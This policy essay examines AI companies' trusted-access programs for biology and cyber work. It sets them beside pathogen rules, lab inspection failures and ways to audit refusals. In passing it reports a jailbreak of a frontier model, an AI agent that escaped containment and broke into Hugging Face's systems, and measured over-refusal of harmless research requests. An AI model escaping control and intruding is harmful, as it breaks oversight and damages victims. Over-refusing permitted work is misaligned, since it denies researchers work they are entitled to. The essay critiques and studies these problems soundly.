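The suspicion about weapons is different because the users might have been able to answer it. A doctoral student whose institute bought access through the platform may not have known where the requests went. The chikungunya scientist might have had approval from a biosafety committee, or might have hidden the purpose because honest questions kept triggering the filter. Tom's Guide doesn't mention any of them getting a chance to reply, before or after. It also doesn't name them, which limits the harm to their reputations. But a company that passed their names to other AI developers or to a government would have a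 stronger reason to hear from them first.

Anthropic could invite a reply after closing an account and keep the account closed while someone reads the reply. This would take little effort, and an attacker would learn only that Anthropic had noticed, which was already clear from the closure.

### "At our sole discretion"

Online services often reserve the right to end a customer's access at their sole discretion. Such a clause lets a company act within minutes and avoid a lawsuit over whether its suspicion was strong enough. US courts generally enforce these clauses, although many states expect a company to use its discretion in good faith.

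The clause lets the company end the virologist's access for any reason, without distinguishing between them. The company can use it against a terrorist, or because she complained on a forum, or because a product manager wants to simplify the tiers, and she can't tell which reason applied. A company could keep the clause for real emergencies and still promise, in its program rules, how it will normally use it. In June Anthropic asked that the government's power to block models be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Those are reasonable tests for the company's power over users too, even though a government can do more damage with such a power.

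### Limits on an emergency power

| | Trigger | Who loses access | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA suspension | Imminent danger, with a statutory definition | One registered person or business | None | Hearing, often more than a year later |
| Commerce, June 2026 | "Unacceptable risk" of foreign military use | Every foreign national, and in practice everyone | None | Appeal to the signer's subordinate |
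| OpenAI, August 2026 | Fault in verification | Affected individuals in the Blue tier | None | New application |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Concealment combined with sensitive research | Users of the suspicious accounts | None reported | None reported |

A stated trigger tells people what to avoid and gives a reviewer something to check. The DEA's definition does this fairly well, because a reviewer can ask what the person failed to do and why the threat was immediate. "Unacceptable risk" leaves everything to whoever decides what is acceptable. For jailbreaks, Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that scores

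1. how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
4. how easily others could find it

Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored low on the first two. A scale like this could be a good trigger for suspension, but the companies that would face it are writing the scale, so the government would need its own testers to do the scoring.

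The company should restrict only the person or ability that poses the danger, so that a suspended researcher's colleagues keep their access. Fable already sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, so officials could have told Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests there until it had fixed the jailbreak. This would have barely affected other users, such as lawyers drafting contracts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the government for lacking such intermediate remedies. If a narrow measure fails because officials misjudged the danger, they can widen it.

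An expiry date makes the decision-maker act again if it wants the suspension to continue. Without one, the easiest course is to do nothing, which leaves the person suspended. When a federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason. Under the same limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June, and Lutnick would have had to explain that day why Fable needed to stay off.

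If a suspension ends automatically when the review deadline passes, an attacker might regain access because a busy reviewer missed the date. A company can prevent this at its most dangerous tiers by keeping the account closed and sending the overdue case to a senior reviewer, who must decide it within a day or two. At the lower tiers, where a mistake does less harm, the company should restore access once the deadline passes.

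The review has to come before the expiry date, and the reviewer shouldn't report to the person who ordered the suspension. Unlike in a full appeal, the reviewer only has to decide whether the trigger was met and whether a smaller measure would be enough. For the virologist, that might take an hour with her request history and a phone call to her biosafety committee. A slower procedure can decide whether she keeps her access permanently, as long as she isn't locked out in the meantime.

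## Chilling effects on legitimate research

A virologist who knows that a company can end her access without a hearing may decide not to build a project around its model. If she never applies, the company's refusal figures won't include her. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid or abandon lawful work because of a rule or because they fear how officials will enforce it. The phrase comes from American free speech cases, in which judges worried that a harsh or vague law would silence people it didn't apply to.

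Rules can hold research back in three other ways, which need different remedies.

| | What happens to the virologist | Who has a record of it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | She applies to work with Nipah and the CDC turns her down | The CDC | An appeal |
| Added cost | She does the work but spends months on paperwork | Her university, in part | Simpler forms |
| Displacement | She moves the project to a laboratory abroad, or to another company's AI model | The new host | Depends on how careful the new host is |
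| Chilling effect | She studies a harmless virus instead, for fear of breaking a rule by accident | Nobody | Clearer rules, proportionate penalties |

The categories overlap, since enough paperwork will eventually persuade someone to study something else.

Suppose 1,000 biologists could lawfully use a restricted model. Of these, 400 apply and the company refuses 20. Of the 600 who don't apply, 300 are happy with the ordinary model, 200 use a competitor's, and 100 wanted access but expected a refusal or didn't want the company to monitor them. The chilling effect therefore excludes five times as many biologists as refusals do, but the company's records don't distinguish those 100 from the other 500 who didn't apply.

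Measuring a chilling effect requires estimating how much research would have happened without the rule. The usual method is to compare changes in the field the rule covers with changes in a similar field it doesn't cover.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In a 2010 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure whether the select agent rules discouraged research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2001 and 2002 laws, leaving out review articles and others that the rules wouldn't affect. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and isn't a select agent.

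The restricted fields grew. Scientists published more papers each year, new researchers arrived, and more institutions took part, although the team had expected a few gatekeeper laboratories to take over. But each paper cost far more. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the number of papers per million dollars of research funding:

| | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
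| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so something other than the select agent rules was raising costs. Dividing by that change leaves a smaller effect for anthrax:

(17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 3.7

and for Ebola the same sum gives about 1.5.

Even these numbers probably overstate the rules' effect, because funding surged after the anthrax letters. In a hypothetical case, $10 million a year pays for 170 anthrax papers. The government then adds $90 million, much of it for animal tests of vaccines and for high-containment laboratories, and gets another 130 papers. The average falls from 17 papers per million dollars to 3, even with no extra paperwork for scientists. Morse, a CDC scientist who helped design the original select agent controls, lists other possible causes, including the rising price of laboratory animals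 and universities' habit of charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants.

The study did find two changes that look more like people leaving. Authors entered and left select agent research faster than *Klebsiella* research, though Morse suggests that some were graduate students who moved on after their degrees. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in the part of anthrax research that didn't need live, virulent bacteria. The rules on possession hardly affect that work, so paperwork probably doesn't explain the decline. Scientists may have been more cautious than the law required, or funders may have preferred American teams.

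In interviews, researchers mostly describe the burdens of biosecurity regulations. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that she got into a top-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, but that newcomers needed six to nine months by the time of the interview. She had also waited nine months for a sample, held in Germany, of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. She continued her work and called the regulations "the price of doing business".

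The clearest case of people giving up involves valley fever, a lung disease common in Arizona. John Galgiani, who studied it, relied on other laboratories to send him strains from sick patients. When the new transport rules arrived, those laboratories began destroying the samples, according to The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*. They could still lawfully send them to him, but destroying them was less trouble. The government later took the fungus off the select agent list. Other curators reportedly destroyed whole collections of microbes too, but Morse points out that some collections were already short of money and that the select agent program tried to find new homes for unwanted ones.

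### Thomas Butler and Steven Kurtz

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague expert at Texas Tech University, told the university's safety officers that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. About sixty law enforcement officers responded, questioned him and arrested him. He had brought some of his cultures back from Tanzania, where he had been studying patients. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, noted that the Army, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration had reportedly encouraged his research there.

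Prosecutors charged the plague researcher Thomas Butler with 69 crimes, including lying to investigators, moving plague without permits, tax fraud and keeping clinical trial payments that belonged to the university. He rejected a plea bargain of six months in prison. ScienceNOW (2004) reported that the jury acquitted him of the central lying charge and most of the plague charges. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 of which the Fifth Circuit describes as contract-related. The other three concerned a mislabelled package of plague bacteria that he had sent back to Tanzania.

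When Judge Sam Cummings sentenced Thomas Butler in U.S. District Court, he said that few of his cases had so much potential to affect science. He acknowledged that Butler's research had helped to save millions of lives (Federation of American Scientists, *The Case of Thomas Butler*, 2006) and sentenced him to two years, less than the guidelines suggested. Butler lost his appeals and was released in December 2005. He later agreed to pay $34,700 and give up his right to export for ten years, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Imposes Fine for Export of Coal to Newcastle*.

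Butler's case might make other scientists more careful to get export permits and to tell their universities about outside payments, which the government presumably wanted. It might also convince them that reporting missing vials is dangerous, since the investigation began with Butler's own report. That would weaken a safety system that depends on honest reports.

Steven Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, made installations about biotechnology and kept bacteria in petri dishes at home. In May 2004 his wife died in the night, and he called an ambulance. Police noticed the dishes and called the FBI, which held him for 22 hours while agents in protective suits searched the house. Within about a week, New York's health commissioner had found that nothing in the house was dangerous and that Kurtz's wife had died of natural causes.

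A grand jury refused to bring bioterrorism charges but indicted Kurtz for mail and wire fraud over the way he had obtained $256 worth of harmless bacteria with help from Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of corporate accounting scandals, had raised the maximum sentence for those crimes from five years to twenty. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2007 and paid a $500 fine. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz because his alleged acts wouldn't have been a crime even if he had done them.

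Kurtz kept making art until he died in 2025, so the case didn't chill him. But the case gave any geneticist who read about Ferrell a good reason to refuse the next artist who asked for help, though nobody knows how many did.

There is a little evidence about scientists in general. Morse writes that more than one prominent researcher publicly announced they would leave select agent work rather than comply with the new laws. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003) reported, months before Butler's trial, that scientists were changing fields for fear of prison sentences of up to ten years. The article focused on Tom Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut whom prosecutors had charged after he kept two vials of anthrax-infected tissue that he should have destroyed.

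Sutton (2009), in *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety*, wrote to 509 scientists who led funded biodefence projects, and 198 replied. Asked how much they worried about breaking the rules by accident and damaging their careers, 64% chose 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asked about injury or death at work, 84% chose 1, 2 or 3. These scientists handle deadly pathogens, yet they seemed more worried about their careers than their safety. Sutton exaggerates the difference, however, by counting the middle answer as high concern in the first question and low concern in the second. The survey also missed anyone who had already quit, because everyone in the sample still had a grant.

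Of these scientists, 93.4% thought the government should regulate select agents. They wanted to know what the rules required, and 59% said they would use an anonymous hotline for legal questions. Sutton's centre opened one in 2008, at the university that had employed Butler. An AI company could cheaply set up a similar hotline. A biologist with approved access who isn't sure whether it covers a new project should be able to ask without risking that access.

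### Psychedelics, cannabis and the Schedule I rules

In a 2013 article in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols argued that Schedule I and its foreign equivalents had held back the study of cannabis, MDMA and psychedelics for decades. Researchers need special licences and secure storage, few companies will make the drugs to medical standards, and funders and ethics boards are wary. All three had long campaigned for reform. Nutt had chaired the British government's drugs advisory council until a minister dismissed him in 2009 for criticising government policy.

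Psychiatrists gave LSD to many thousands of patients in the 1950s and 1960s, and then the research nearly stopped. Sandoz, the company that made LSD, stopped supplying it several years before the 1970 law that restricted the drug, so that law alone doesn't explain the decline. The historian Matthew Oram attributes much of it to a 1962 law that required drug companies to prove that their products worked. LSD therapy was hard to test in controlled trials because it depended heavily on the therapist and the setting.

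Later events also complicate the argument. Scientists at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere revived research on psilocybin in the 2000s, while it was still in Schedule I. The law alone therefore can't explain both the long gap and the revival, and money, reputation and a few determined people must account for part of the difference. The number of registered marijuana researchers also grew by about 40% in the two years when the DEA did not answer the would-be growers.

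More cautious reviews still find barriers. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that the rules, including marijuana's place in Schedule I, impeded research on its health effects. Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress in 2020 that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new Schedule I registration. Both accounts describe cost and delay, but neither includes a count of students who chose another subject.

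The HALT Fentanyl Act has since created a fairly good test, because it lets only some researchers start work without waiting for approval. If new projects increase mainly among those researchers, the paperwork was probably discouraging research.

### The 2025 suspensions of pathogen research

President Trump's May 2025 order on "dangerous gain-of-function" research also covered experiments that make pathogens resistant to drugs that doctors use. The National Institutes of Health asked grant holders to identify such projects within weeks. By July it had flagged more than 40 for possible suspension, including some on tuberculosis, according to the journal *Science*. Tuberculosis researchers routinely grow drug-resistant bacteria because the mutations show how a drug works and how patients' infections may escape it.

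For the scientists whose funding stopped, the effect was close to a direct refusal. Others had to guess whether the definition covered their work, and the penalties gave their employers a strong reason to assume it did. Agencies can treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own, and can bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

Suppose a university gets $200 million a year in such grants, and one of its professors has a $500,000 project that is almost certainly allowed. If there is even a one-in-1,000 chance that officials decide otherwise and impose the full penalty, the expected loss is

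0.001 × 5 × $200 million = $1 million

or twice the value of the grant. A sensible administrator would tell the professor to study something else. The order gave the White House 120 days to replace the old policy, and the deadline passed without a new one, so nobody could reduce that uncertainty by reading the rules.

A very severe penalty can chill research even if officials rarely impose it. An AI company's power to close a university's whole account because of one laboratory's requests can have the same effect.

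### Researchers whom AI models block

Complaints about AI safeguards are numerous and recent, but most come from people who chose to post them. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan describes asking whether a cell's acidity changes while a virus reproduces inside it. OpenAI's filter blocked the answer and suggested applying for trusted access, but nobody could apply because the virologist pays for a personal account and the university has no institutional one. Another poster only wanted a finished manuscript proofread. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, csernab reports blocks on debugging code and searching for papers, and asks whether researchers will have to move to other tools.

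Security researchers made similar complaints when Fable 5 came out in June. Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to get a weaker model, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

Controlled tests suggest that the complaints aren't just bad luck. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 protein design requests to 19 AI models. The requests came in matched groups of three, which set the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from a select agent. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To judge whether a model refuses the right things, the team used a score called Youden's *J*:

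*J* = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. The best score, 0.787, went to xAI's Grok 4.20, which ranked only seventh for refusals. Turner (2026) points out in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless requests, up from 33% for the previous version, but was no better at catching the high-risk ones.

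The score has a weakness, because some of the high-risk requests are for defensive work. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is how an antidote might work. A model that refuses this request is scored as cautious, even though the refusal may delay a treatment. The team, whose employer sells AI tools for biology, ran the tests in May, before Anthropic loosened its filters.

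A scientist whose request is blocked may still rephrase the question or look up the answer, so there is much better evidence that work has moved to other models than that it has been lost. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It asked a leading American model to help analyse the attack, but the safeguards blocked the work. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers and used it to go through more than 17,000 log entries, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that the intruder was an agent built with OpenAI's technology that had escaped containment.

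Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, earns a living from open models and has opposed restrictions on them for years. The story is still credible because it describes a specific task that one model blocked and another completed. Delangue also said that a defender in the middle of an attack can't risk having its account flagged. That risk is a chilling effect in the strict sense, because it would apply even if the American model would have completed the task.

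A single case can't show how many defenders have switched. The alternative is also becoming less available, since Z.ai limited its next model, GLM-5.3, to selected security partners in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders can keep their existing copies of GLM 5.2, but these will fall further behind the attackers' tools.

Anthropic's own figures are the best evidence that many of the blocks were unnecessary. In August and September it announced large cuts in biology and cyber blocks, which it judged it could make safely. But the figures cover only blocks, so they don't show how much work people gave up because of the old filters, or whether those who left came back.

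An AI company could measure chilling effects far better than Dias and her colleagues could. The next time it loosens a filter, it could do so two months early for a random half of its verified biologists, then compare how many in each half still use the model and what they use it for. The other half would be the control, so the study wouldn't need a different bacterium for comparison.

### An award that nobody could use

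In *After the Award* (2026), Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, describes an obstacle that wouldn't appear in any company's figures. Lavinda had won a free 25-seat AI workspace for a research group at a US university, which the paper doesn't name. Under university policy, staff were supposed to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data only. The system created a ticket, but nobody had answered after 18 days, and the university still hadn't replied when the paper came out.

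From the company's side, the award was a success, and the university hadn't refused anything. Lavinda had met every condition but still could not safely begin, while a colleague who had never read the policy could have started on the first day. A rule that nobody administers delays the most careful researchers and has little effect on the others.

This is one first-person account, and 18 days is a short wait compared with the DEA's. Lavinda also examined the published terms of ten programs that offer researchers AI models or computing power, using two separate AI-assisted readings. She expected many hidden requirements for institutions but found only three. Nine programs stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven didn't report whether recipients used what they received. Eight or nine, depending on the reading, left it unclear whether a winner could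 begin without a further step by the university.

### Deterrence that the rules intend

Some of this deterrence is deliberate. Rules on pathogens are meant to discourage people like Larry Wayne Harris from ordering plague by mail, and scientists from keeping vials they don't need. If a student decides not to store anthrax tissue in a freezer because of Foral's case, the law has had its intended effect.

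The benefits of the rules are as hard to measure as the costs. According to Morse, laboratories reported 727 losses or releases of select agents and no thefts between 2004 and 2010. But there is no equivalent count from before the rules, and would-be thieves who gave up are as hard to count as scientists who did.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) offers a reason to deter outsiders in particular. Many doctors could poison someone without getting caught, but hardly any do, partly because their years of training also teach them a professional code. An AI model can supply the ability without the training. An access program that asks for credentials restores some of the link between ability and training.

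This is a good argument for turning away an anonymous stranger who wants an exploit, but not for blocking the virologist in Taiwan, who had the training and lacked only an institutional account. A company can judge whether its deterrence is working by looking at who stays away. If most of them are trained scientists at universities with small budgets, the rule is excluding people for lack of money.

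Defenders of the companies also argue that access programs widen access. Anthropic opened its Mythos models to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries around the beginning of June, and OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers of defences against biological attacks. If the companies would otherwise have released these models to nobody, the programs helped everyone they admitted and left no one worse off. Turner, who criticises careless refusals, calls vetted access sensible for a tool whose offensive and defensive uses are the same.

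The argument is weaker if the company would otherwise have released the model to everyone with a lighter filter. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it would have, although the government's shutdown of Fable in June suggests that a light filter wasn't always an option.

A trusted access program can also make a company less eager to fix its filter, because staff can tell anyone who complains to apply. When csernab wrote that trusted access seemed out of reach for individuals, OpenAI replied with a link to the application, which is for organisations. Anthropic, however, loosened its biology filter shortly before it announced its life sciences program. That change helped many biologists without requiring them to apply.

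## Auditing researchers and the bodies that vet them

An appeal can correct one refusal, if the applicant has the time and patience to fight it. But somebody has to look at many decisions, including the ones nobody complained about, to find out whether a company's reviewers are usually right and whether they are harder on some applicants than on others.

In an audit, someone who didn't do the work checks records and practice against a standard. Auditors of a vetting system can check both the approved people and the gatekeeper. They might check whether the virologist uses her Nipah virus only for the registered project, or whether the CDC or an AI company admits the right people and applies the same standard to everyone. The older systems put most of their effort into checking the approved people.

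### What laboratories must record

The USDA's version of the rule, *§ 121.17 Records* in the eCFR, requires a laboratory to record every select agent in long-term storage, along with who took it out, when, and why. The laboratory must also log who enters the room and when, explain any discrepancy in writing, and keep the records for three years. Inspectors can demand laboratory notebooks too. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* adds that the laboratory must inspect itself every year and account for each vial.

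The virologist inventories her LSD every two years and keeps her records for two years. According to DEA training slides, the registered person is responsible for these records, not her lab assistant or her university.

Federal inspectors return to a registered select agent laboratory before each renewal and normally at least once in between. A visit can last a day, or a couple of weeks with up to ten inspectors. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered laboratories and carried out 196 inspections. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. They recovered one, and the other eight turned out to be record-keeping errors.

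These records are good for detecting missing vials, but no vial was missing in the two anthrax failures that did most to discredit the system.

### Anthrax at the CDC, 2014

Scientists in a bioterrorism laboratory at the CDC's Atlanta campus wanted to test whether a machine that recognises bacteria by their proteins could identify anthrax faster. The machine was in a laboratory with lower containment, so they had to kill the bacteria first. On 5 June 2014 one of them treated anthrax and seven other select agents with acid, following a method that colleagues had worked out for *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which can survive chemicals that kill ordinary cells.

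The scientist took a portion of each sample after ten minutes in the acid and spread it on a plate to check that the bacteria were dead. The colleagues' method allowed 48 hours for any growth to appear, but the scientist had understood from a phone call that 24 were enough. Nothing had grown by then, so the samples went to the less protected laboratories.

The scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away. The steriliser's door was hard to open, so the plates went back into the incubator, and on 13 June a colleague found anthrax growing on one of them. In its own report, the CDC (2014) acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the problem if the plates had gone into the steriliser.

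CDC director Thomas Frieden told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff and later decided that only about half of them could have been exposed. Nobody fell ill. The samples that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the acid, and when the CDC repeated that treatment on 50,000 spores, only four grew.

The main cause was that no senior scientist had reviewed a written plan for the experiment. Staff also used a dangerous strain where a harmless one would have done, and didn't know the published research on killing spores. The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two others in 2006. The CDC responded by requiring a principal investigator's signature before anyone shipped DNA from these bacteria. The 2014 samples contained protein, and the staff didn't follow that procedure.

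Because the CDC can't credibly investigate itself, USDA inspectors spent two weeks in its laboratories. They found lapses that the CDC's own account had left out, such as expired disinfectant and keys left in refrigerators that held anthrax (Begley and Morgan 2014, *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*).

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, grew anthrax, treated it with gamma radiation to kill it, and supplied it to laboratories that develop defences against biological weapons. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that one of these samples contained live spores.

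Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004, tested each one and issued it a "death certificate". The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) reports that 17 of the 33 batches still in stock contained live spores when staff retested them with a new CDC method. Dugway had sent live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors in 575 shipments, according to *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) from GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. The recipients were in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Nobody became infected, because each sample held few live spores and the recipients took precautions.

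Part of the problem was statistical. A laboratory can only test part of a batch, because testing uses the material up. Suppose that a batch contains five live spores and the laboratory tests a twentieth of it. The chance that the tested part includes any of the five is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

so about three times in four the laboratory would certify a live batch as dead. The Army investigators pointed out that the rules nevertheless treated "dead" as a certainty. One live spore was enough to require registration, while a laboratory that received dead anthrax didn't have to register at all.

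Inspections should have exposed this weakness. But the inspectors, who came every two or three years, read written procedures and looked at the state of the building, and never reviewed how Dugway produced its dead anthrax. Laboratories prepared at length for announced visits and tended to cut back their select agent work while the inspectors were there. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that some military laboratories had been inspected irregularly or not at all.

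Investigators disagreed about how much the staff were to blame. According to Inside Defense, a Pentagon review in July 2015 concluded that they seemed to have followed their protocols correctly but that the protocols were deficient. The Army's report in December found that some staff had manipulated the documents behind the death certificates, and that managers had played down earlier accidents. It couldn't show that any one of these failings caused the shipments, but it named twelve people whom the Army should consider holding accountable.

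Since 2017, a laboratory that kills a select agent must keep data showing that its method works and send a signed certificate with every shipment. The data matter more than the certificate, which on its own may record only a belief that the agent is dead, as Dugway's certificates for anthrax did.

### Why vetting didn't prevent this

The law required everyone who handled live anthrax at the two laboratories to pass the FBI check, which doesn't cover competence. A scientist with a clean record may still not know that spores can survive ten minutes in acid.

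Clearance may even have made matters worse, because a scientist who receives a sample from an Army laboratory with cleared staff and a signed certificate has little reason to test it again. It took eleven years for a recipient to report a live sample.

An approved AI user can also cause harm unintentionally. A penetration tester with Red Team Access could type the wrong address and attack a hospital that never agreed to a test, leave a working exploit in a public folder, or have their login stolen. Anthropic tries to reduce the risk of theft by making organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will ban long-lived keys even in its lowest cyber tier. Its software can check some of these requirements, but for others, such as background checks on staff, applicants only attest that they comply, which is roughly the kind of evidence a death certificate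 provided.

### When the inspectors inspect themselves

The CDC and the USDA own laboratories that hold select agents, and they also run the program that inspects such laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) examined how they handled this conflict. Under a 2012 agreement, USDA inspectors were to lead inspections of CDC laboratories. In March 2015 the agencies added that the CDC would lead inspections of USDA laboratories. Later that year, USDA inspectors still led at least three inspections of USDA laboratories, including one that belonged to the inspectors' own agency within the department. Officials said they had overlooked the change.

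A year earlier, GAO had found a more direct sign of uneven treatment. When laboratories failed to kill a pathogen completely, the program referred some of them for investigation and possible penalties, but according to HSToday it did not refer two 2014 incidents in the health department, which includes the CDC. The program had no written criteria for these referrals, so nobody could show whether the exception was favouritism or a considered judgement. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), GAO could not establish how many such failures there had been since 2003.

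Many experts GAO consulted also thought inspectors spent their time on the wrong things. Inspectors counted vials and checked that "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another, although laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003 and kept having accidents. USDA officials reasonably replied that Congress had set up the program to prevent terrorism. They also admitted that it is much easier to check whether a door has a lock than whether people work safely behind it. Auditors of AI access programs will also be tempted to focus on what is easy to check.

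The agencies carried out all eleven of GAO's recommendations. Since December 2017 each has led the inspections of the other's laboratories, and staff confirm this before and after every visit. An outside review in 2019 produced eight more recommendations. By 2020 the program was using each laboratory's size, agents and compliance record to decide how often to inspect it. The new procedures deal with the conflict of interest that GAO described, but they aren't evidence that laboratories have become safer. The two agencies still run the program, whereas in Great Britain a separate health and safety agency oversees the laboratories.

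### A log of refusals

To check a gatekeeper, an auditor needs records of its decisions. GAO could criticise the uneven referrals because the program had kept some record of what it referred. An AI company could keep a decision log with one entry for each refusal:

| Field | Entry for the virologist | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria version | Biology rules, version 4 | Whether staff applied the rules in force that day |
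| Evidence seen | Passport, grant letter, unanswered email to her department | Whether the evidence supports the reason |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 17, or the software and its version | Whether one reviewer refuses far more people than the others |
| Reason code | Employer not confirmed | Whether similar applicants got the same answer |
| Time taken | 19 days, 17 of them waiting for the university | Whether some groups wait longer |
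| Result of any appeal | Reversed after a phone call | Whether reversals cluster around one rule or reviewer |

Auditors need to know which version of the criteria applied to a decision because these companies revise their rules every few months. Otherwise, an auditor in March might judge an October refusal by conditions that were added later.

The company should write similar entries for approvals. If Reviewer 17 refused the virologist because her department didn't answer an email, the auditor needs to know whether the same reviewer approved ten other people whose departments didn't answer either. The log should also include applications still awaiting a decision, which the DEA's averages left out.

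Dugway's death certificates show why an auditor shouldn't trust an organisation's own records without checking them. A company can make its log hard to alter undetected by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The company would send the auditor the hash of each day's log that evening. If the auditor later calculated a different hash from the same day's log, somebody must have edited it. A reviewer could still enter a false reason for a refusal, so the auditor should also phone some of the refused applicants and ask what they submitted.

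### How many refusals to check

Auditors can tell from the file whether a refusal followed the company's rules and rested on true facts, but not whether the applicant was secretly an attacker. A "wrong" refusal here means one that broke the rules or relied on false facts. Refusing an honest person isn't necessarily wrong in this sense, since strict rules can exclude many honest people even when the company follows them perfectly.

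Suppose that 5% of refusals are wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen refusal is sound is 0.95, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. A random sample of *n* therefore contains at least one wrong refusal with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For *n* = 59 this is 95.2%, and for *n* = 58 it is just under 95%. So if an auditor checks 59 refusals and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 5%. Lower error rates need larger samples:

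| Share of refusals that are wrong | Sample with a 95% chance of containing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hold whether the company refused 2,000 people or 200,000, though a company that refused only 60 should have every refusal checked. At three hours a file, checking 59 refusals takes about 180 hours, or about a month of one person's work.

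The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong refusal. If the auditor misses half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 59 drops to about 78%, and the sample has to grow to 119 to restore the original chance. The CDC's scientists made a similar mistake when they stopped checking their plates after 24 hours, which can miss later growth.

A company can't tell how common wrong refusals are from finding one, so it needs a bigger sample. If 20 out of 400 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. A sample from the whole program may include only two or three people from, say, African universities, so an auditor who wants to know how the company treats them needs a separate sample of that group.

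Random sampling is almost useless for finding attackers among approved users. In the example of 100,000 applicants, the check approved one attacker and about 98,000 honest people, so a random sample of 59 has about a 0.06% chance of including the attacker. Auditors have to look for false approvals in other ways, such as applying with forged documents to see whether they are approved.

### Test applications in pairs

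A log can show that a company refuses Nigerian applicants more often than American ones, but not whether the cause is discrimination or weaker evidence from the Nigerians. An auditor can separate the two explanations by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for one trait, such as nationality. American civil rights groups have tested landlords this way for decades by sending a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes to ask about the same flat.

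Suppose an auditor submits 200 pairs of applications from biologists. The two applicants in each pair have the same university, publications and project, but one has an American passport and the other a Nigerian passport. The company approves both applicants in 170 pairs, refuses both in 10, approves only the American in 16, and approves only the Nigerian in 4.

The 180 pairs with matching results provide little evidence about bias. If nationality made no difference, each of the other 20 would be as likely to go one way as the other. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would then happen only about 1.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The effect is (16 − 4) ÷ 200, or 6 percentage points.

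Paired testing is harder to do with an AI company than with a landlord. Applicants may have to show a physical passport and take a live selfie, and the auditor can't lawfully forge passports. So the company's managers would have to let the auditor insert files after the identity check, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The wording of the two applications in a pair has to vary a little, or the reviewers will notice the duplicates. Their order should be random, in case the software treats the second application as a copy of the first. If software makes the whole decision, the company can just rerun real applications with one field changed.

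A paired test shows that a trait changed the result, but the company may have a lawful reason for considering that trait. Anthropic openly denies individuals access to its higher cyber tiers, and it doesn't offer Claude in every country. The test is most useful for traits that the published rules don't mention.

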